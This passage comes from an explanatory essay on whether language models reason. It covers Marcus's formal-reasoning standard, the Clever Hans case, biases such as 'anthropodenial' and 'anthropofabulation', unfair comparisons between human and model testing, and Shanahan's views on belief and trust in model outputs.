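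Marcus would probably not count an approximate competence as reasoning. His standard is formal reasoning, which applies rules to variables regardless of their content, as algebra does. He thinks AI needs machinery built for this purpose, probably in combination with neural networks. The objection to neural networks that he raised in defence of Apple's puzzle study goes back to his 1998 work.

Models have since written formal proofs millions of lines long, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only match patterns. But Lean, which checked those proofs, is the kind of symbolic system Marcus recommends. The proofs are therefore evidence that he underestimates the models, but they also support his advice on building reliable systems.

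### Judging models by human standards

Both arguments compare models with people, and the comparison can be unfair in either direction. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but it was reacting to small movements that its questioners made without realising. Mitchell uses the case to warn against reading too much into a correct answer.

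The opposite mistake is to overlook an ability because it doesn't look human. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for this, "anthropodenial". Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for one form of it, the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs from the one people use. A model that only looked up memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it would fail on new ones, but a model with an unfamiliar method that worked for all numbers would be. By this reasoning, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds without carrying, should be judged by how many sums its method gets right.

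Unequal test conditions can create a false difference between people and language models. In one study of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, people who had received instructions, practice and feedback did better than models given only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

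Critics can also judge models against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". A researcher might, for example, demand nearly perfect grammar from a model but dismiss people's grammatical mistakes as slips. The paper allows that researchers could correct the bias either by discounting some of the models' errors too or by counting people's errors.

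### One word for several abilities

Much of the disagreement comes from treating reasoning as a single ability. In Beger and colleagues' picture puzzles, the models were better at finding a rule than at applying it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the models were better at solving a problem than at judging someone else's solution. A single verdict on whether these models reason would hide these differences, which are what a user most needs to know about.

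The verdicts also depend on how strict the standard is. Language models reason at least some of the time if reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on one another. A stricter standard requires applying a rule without error whatever the content, which neither models nor people do reliably. Someone who says a model "can't reason" because it failed the car wash question may mean only that it didn't recognise what the errand required. That is a reasonable criticism, but the failure doesn't show whether the same model can follow a proof.

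The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests looking at how we use such words. He earlier wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because it only predicts sequences. Some readers took this to mean that no system built on one could have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He meant that a word such as "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing.

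Shanahan's example is a pot that may or may not have water in it. A person can look, then change what they say. A simple chatbot can't, so Shanahan would not say it has beliefs in the full sense. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as a system gains the ability to see images, run programs or control a robot. He still urges caution, because these systems work so differently from people.

Reasoning differs from belief, as Shanahan had pointed out in the earlier work, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject. A model can therefore reason correctly without observing the world. But Shanahan was also concerned with trust. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, because its internal process follows the logic of the argument. A language model might produce a valid argument without such a process, so to trust the argument, someone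 has to check it or find out how the model produced it.
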